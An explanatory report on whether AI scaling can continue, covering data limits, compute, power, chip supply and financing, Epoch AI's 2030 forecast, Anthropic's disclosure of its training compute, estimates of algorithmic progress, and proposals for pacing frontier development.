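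Roberts and colleagues also tested how well small runs predict larger ones. Their formula forecast the loss of a run with 33 times as much compute to within 1.1%. For a loss of 0.983, that is about 0.011, the same as the difference between that model and its rewriter. A forecast this accurate can therefore still be too rough to show which of two methods is better.

Small training runs can even favor the wrong mixture of text. *K2-Horizon* compared three mixtures, and the best one for a 1.5-billion-parameter model was the one the paper's scaling law predicted would be worst at 32 billion. Mathematics and instruction-style text helped small models quickly but soon stopped adding much, while larger models could make better use of varied web pages. Choosing the wrong mixture would have made little difference in this case, since the predicted scores at 32 billion differed by only about two points.

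A bigger difficulty is that many of the small experiments used knowledge from a model trained on far more text. Llama 3.1 8B, which wrote the megadocs, was trained on some 75,000 times as much text as the student model's original collection. A frontier developer has no model trained on far more text than its own. The most relevant experiments are therefore those that used almost nothing from outside the original text, such as repetition, averaging, and Roberts and colleagues' rewriters trained on the same 5 billion tokens. All of these methods improved on a single pass over the text, but none added facts that the text did not contain.

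The evidence is strongest for training on the same text a second time, because this worked across many model sizes and ratios of text to parameters. A frontier developer with 100 trillion usable tokens could reasonably expect training on them twice to help nearly as much as training once on 200 trillion distinct tokens. Larger savings are plausible, but no published experiment at frontier scale has held back human text and measured how much of the lost performance these methods recover.

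## Can computing power keep growing, and how much depends on it?

The methods that stretch a limited supply of text all take extra compute, and so far developers have been able to buy much more of it every year. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold. The largest training run in its records, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 800 times as much as Chinchilla's.

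Spending has grown almost as fast. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to nearly $10 billion, according to Epoch AI, a rate of almost $40 billion a year. In the whole of 2023 the company spent $433 million. The other growth rates that Epoch AI tracks are lower, especially for the industry as a whole:

| What is growing | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute in frontier training runs, since 2020 | 5-fold |
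| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold |
| Capacity of all the world's AI chips, since 2022 | 3.3-fold |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold |
| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies | 1.7-fold |

These rates can't all continue. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so cloud companies that spend 1.7 times as much as the year before can add about 2.2 times as much new capacity. The leading AI companies can grow faster than that only by taking a larger share of total capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the computing power of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and grew a third faster than the total each year, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as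 fast as the industry makes chips.

### Final training runs are a small part of the bill

Companies use their chips to train the models they release, run experiments, and serve customers (inference). OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, based on company projections reported in the press.

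By a rough calculation, one final training run can use a small share of a company's computing power. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At the same rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 81 million chip-hours, or 100 days on about 34,000 chips. Anthropic had the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025, so the run would have used about 3% of them. At an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip-hour, it would cost $200 million, which is 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute last quarter.

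A company's compute bill can therefore grow fourfold a year while its largest training run hardly grows at all.

### Electrical power

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have published its power capacity over several years. The data centres it rents could draw 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing power grew about 17-fold over those two years, faster than its power supply, because newer chips do more work per watt.

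If that capacity kept tripling every year, it would reach about 460 gigawatts at the end of 2030, roughly the average electricity consumption of the United States. OpenAI forecasts slower growth, to the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027. Reaching 12 gigawatts by the end of that year would require capacity to grow 2.5-fold annually.

A developer can run out of places to connect to the grid long before a country runs out of electricity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American power plants completed in 2023 typically began operating about five years after requesting a grid connection. Developers can avoid some of the wait by generating their own electricity, as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis, or by spreading a training run over several sites. Both options cost more than a large grid connection but require no new technology.

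### Packaging, memory and construction

To finish an AI chip, the manufacturer mounts one or more processors next to stacks of very fast memory, on a base that carries data between them. This step is called advanced packaging, and the Taiwanese company TSMC does most of it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the memory.

Demand for memory is growing because chipmakers are producing more AI chips and putting more memory on each one. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes, its B200 has 192 and its B300 has 288. If chip production doubles and the memory on each chip grows by half, memory makers have to triple their output. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that it had already sold everything it would make in 2026.

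New chip factories take years to build. Micron began building a memory plant in Idaho in 2023 and expected its first output in 2027. Data centres can be ready sooner. xAI fitted out its first one in Memphis, inside an empty factory, in 122 days. Installing the chips takes even less time. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months between delivery and first use in May 2025, and only weeks by the end of that year. Chip supply for the next two years therefore depends mostly on factories that companies have already decided to build, no matter how much customers would pay for more chips.

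So far these shortages have raised prices without stopping growth. The hourly price of renting a processor rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May. Yet Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter, 65% more than in the previous quarter. The new chips are also more powerful, so the computing power it shipped doubled.

In 2024, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to work out which limit would be reached first. They estimated that by 2030 there would be enough chips for a training run of about 9 × 10^29 FLOP, but only enough power for 2 × 10^29. Either run would be hundreds of times larger than Grok 4's, though both estimates had wide margins of error.

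### Who pays?

Money may run short sooner. Mantell and Stewart report that the largest cloud companies' capital investments rose to $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, from $140.6 billion in the previous quarter. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports an expected total of nearly $700 billion for the year, which it says still won't meet demand. Epoch AI's broader estimate of AI investment is nearly $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's output. This investment takes up most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the construction.

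The largest cloud companies have turned to borrowing, and Reuters reported in late November 2026 that they were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank of England warned that this borrowing adds to the risks in the financial system and called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". An example of circular financing is Nvidia's plan, announced in September 2025, to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, a major user of its chips. If OpenAI's sales disappointed, Nvidia could lose both the value of its investment and a large customer.

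Sales have not disappointed yet. OpenAI's annual rate of revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion in August 2026, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Anthropic's grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and more than tripled in the next three months. These companies' revenue is now comparable to their compute bills, which makes the spending look much less reckless than it did two years ago. But the lenders are counting on growth, and chips lose much of their value within a few years, so funding could disappear quickly if revenue stopped growing for a while.

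Even strong revenue can't support the recent growth in computing power for long. Once the leading companies use most of the world's AI chips, they can keep quadrupling their compute every year only if the industry also quadruples the compute it adds each year. With chips becoming 30% more cost-effective each year, investment would have to triple annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $9.5 trillion in 2029, or roughly 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI concludes that this could happen only if AI were already speeding up the whole economy. Without that speedup, it still doesn't expect progress to stop, since constant spending would add chips every year.

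### The forecast to 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, makes the fullest case that scaling can continue. It extends recent trends unless there is an obvious reason for them to stop. On that basis, the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025, in clusters that cost about $200 billion and draw gigawatts of power. Epoch AI found no compelling reason why investment, data, chips or energy would end the trend before 2030. It thought the most likely causes of a change were a loss of confidence among investors, strict regulation, shortages of chips or power, or the automation of AI research, which could speed up scaling.

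The supply of AI chips was a tight constraint in the forecast. A frontier training run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI capacity while it was under way, and Epoch AI expected that capacity to grow only 2.3-fold a year. If training compute grew fourfold a year and runs did not get longer, a single run in 2030 would occupy about 40% of all the AI chips in the world. If capacity instead grew 2.6-fold a year, as it did in the latest year measured, the share would be about a fifth, which is more plausible but still very large.

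| | Forecast growth per year | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Installed AI chips | 2.3-fold | 3-fold in 2025, 2.6-fold in the latest year measured |
| AI companies' revenue | 3-fold | 3-fold at OpenAI, 9-fold at Anthropic in 2025 |
| Power for frontier AI | 2.1-fold | 3-fold at OpenAI in 2025 |
| Frontier training compute | 4- to 5-fold | No known run larger than Grok 4's |

Chips, money and power have kept pace with the forecast or beaten it, but the largest known training run, in the last row, has fallen behind. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and on trend the largest run by now should be around 4 × 10^27 FLOP. A developer may have done a run that large in secret, and Epoch AI could have missed it because it has had little data on closed models since early 2025. Or developers may have found better uses for their chips.

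AI capabilities advanced before any such run. *AI in 2030* cited proving a substantial new theorem without human help as an example of a task on which scaling had brought little improvement. Little more than a year later, an internal Claude model found the counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem.

### Anthropic's disclosure

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, led the 2020 study that persuaded many developers to build larger models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that most of the recent growth in capabilities has come from algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, under a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. Kaplan adds that public estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high.

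Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said the same day that some of the models took considerably less computing power. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish also argued a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss capable models, and said Anthropic recommends 10^25. The lower threshold would bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation, so the company is not using the disclosure to escape scrutiny.

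Outside estimates had been higher. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the forum writer Vladimir Nesov recalls estimating that the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but now thinks it used about half as much hardware. Nesov also points out that "most" allows for exceptions, and Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded 10^26 FLOP. The disclosure shows that a developer can advance the frontier without enormous training runs, but not that its best model came from a small one.

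Kaplan's comparison of loss with test scores gives more direct evidence. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures, which use Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

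GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text almost equally well, but reinforcement learning made o1 and o3 far more capable. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but scored below o1 and o3. Reinforcement learning also takes compute, so the table gives little indication of how much total compute the gains required.

### How to measure a better algorithm

Researchers usually measure efficiency by how much less training compute a newer model needs to match an older one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that "algorithmic progress" is a slightly misleading name for these gains, because better data also contributes to them.

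It is hard to tell when two models match, since most tests become too easy within a few years and old and new models rarely take the same ones. Ho and colleagues dealt with this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) by placing models and tests on one scale. In simplified form,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and s is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If an old model and a middling one took an easy test, and the middling one and a new one took a hard test, the middling model links the other two. The researchers can then compare how much training compute models of the same capability needed in different years. They estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a capability that took 6 × 10^25 FLOP one year would take 10^25 the next.

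Other estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. An earlier study by Ho and colleagues, covering pre-training from 2012 to 2023, found a threefold gain per year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16-fold to 60-fold for 2023 to 2025, with post-training included. A reader on LessWrong replied that this result came mainly from Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so any later model that matched them with less compute looks like a large gain in efficiency. The reply is persuasive, and it means that the high figures are a better measure of how fast others can catch up with an inefficient leader than of how fast the best methods improve.

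Gains in efficiency multiply gains in compute, so logarithms give the share that each contributes. With sixfold efficiency and fivefold compute, efficiency accounts for ln 6 / (ln 6 + ln 5), or 53%:

| Efficiency gain per year | Share of progress if compute grows 5-fold | Share if compute grows 2-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 41% | 61% |
| 6-fold | 53% | 72% |
| 16-fold | 63% | 80% |
| 60-fold | 72% | 86% |

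Given the industry's long-run trend, Ho and colleagues' estimate attributes only about half of progress to algorithms. Kaplan's stronger statement is consistent with that estimate if Anthropic's training runs have grown more slowly than the trend, as the disclosure suggests. The accounting also overstates efficiency when a small model learns from a large model's outputs. It normally counts only the small model's training, although that model could not have been trained with so little computing power without the large one.

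### Better algorithms need compute too

Researchers find better algorithms by trying many ideas, most of which fail, and each trial requires computing power. Despite the emphasis on algorithms, Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this, taken from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

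software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Ten times the labour, including work by AI agents, speeds up progress by a factor of about 3.5 if the chips stay the same. If the company also buys four times the compute for experiments, the factor is 6.6. The exponents behind these figures are guesses, but with other exponents it would still be true that people without chips can't find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli argues that once AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more chips for them. Allowing for this cuts AI's share of Anthropic's recent acceleration from the 80% that METR estimated to under half.

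Some ideas also need to be tested in large experiments, because they hardly help small models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a new design that saves 10% of the compute at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. A developer who tested it only on small models might discard it. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, seems to be a real example. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that its advantage over the design it replaced grows with scale.

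If the best ideas help only in ever larger training runs, a stall in chip supply would slow algorithmic progress soon after it slowed the growth of compute. Davidson thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and the scale of their runs changes little in that time. The companies have the data that would settle the question, and Davidson asks them to publish it.

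### Limits that developers choose

A developer can also decide to slow down. On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The company will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

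*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so most of the work that improves the next model still happens on schedule. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if developers kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress.

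Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. During the wait, researchers would use the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Limiting experiments has a much larger estimated effect. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a company that uses 64% of its compute for research into new capabilities. They roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would gain a year.

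OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested another kind of limit, in which companies agree not to train models below a certain loss until they understand them better. Kaplan objects that such a rule would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. The rule would also be easy to cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have a very high loss on ordinary text.

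The estimates of delay all come from the AI Futures Project or from people using its model, so they don't independently confirm one another. The model also gives a lot of weight to research that continues between large training runs. If the most valuable discoveries require full-scale runs, postponing one by six weeks would cause a delay of well over three days.
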